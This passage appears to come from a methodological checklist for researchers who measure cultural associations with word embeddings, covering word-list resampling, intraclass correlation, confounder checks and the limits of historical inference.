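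4. Does the stated uncertainty cover the choice of words as well as the number of respondents? Sakai and colleagues resampled their word lists for every year because WEAT scores depend on them. To compare versions of a measure, Li and colleagues recommend an intraclass correlation, which, unlike a Pearson correlation, falls if a new setting shifts all the scores.
5. Did the author test specific confounders, such as word frequency and pleasantness? The score should agree with ratings of its own concept better than with ratings of related ones. Plisiecki also suggests asking people who don't know the intended concept to label the words nearest to a direction. If they call the rich end of a class dimension "praise", the seeds need work.
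6. Do the conclusions stay within the words, groups and periods that the author checked? With only a present-day survey, the historian can report that "boxing" lies nearer to words for poverty than to words for wealth in books from the 1920s. To say that Americans of the time saw boxing as a working-class sport, the historian needs evidence from the period, such as letters or diaries.
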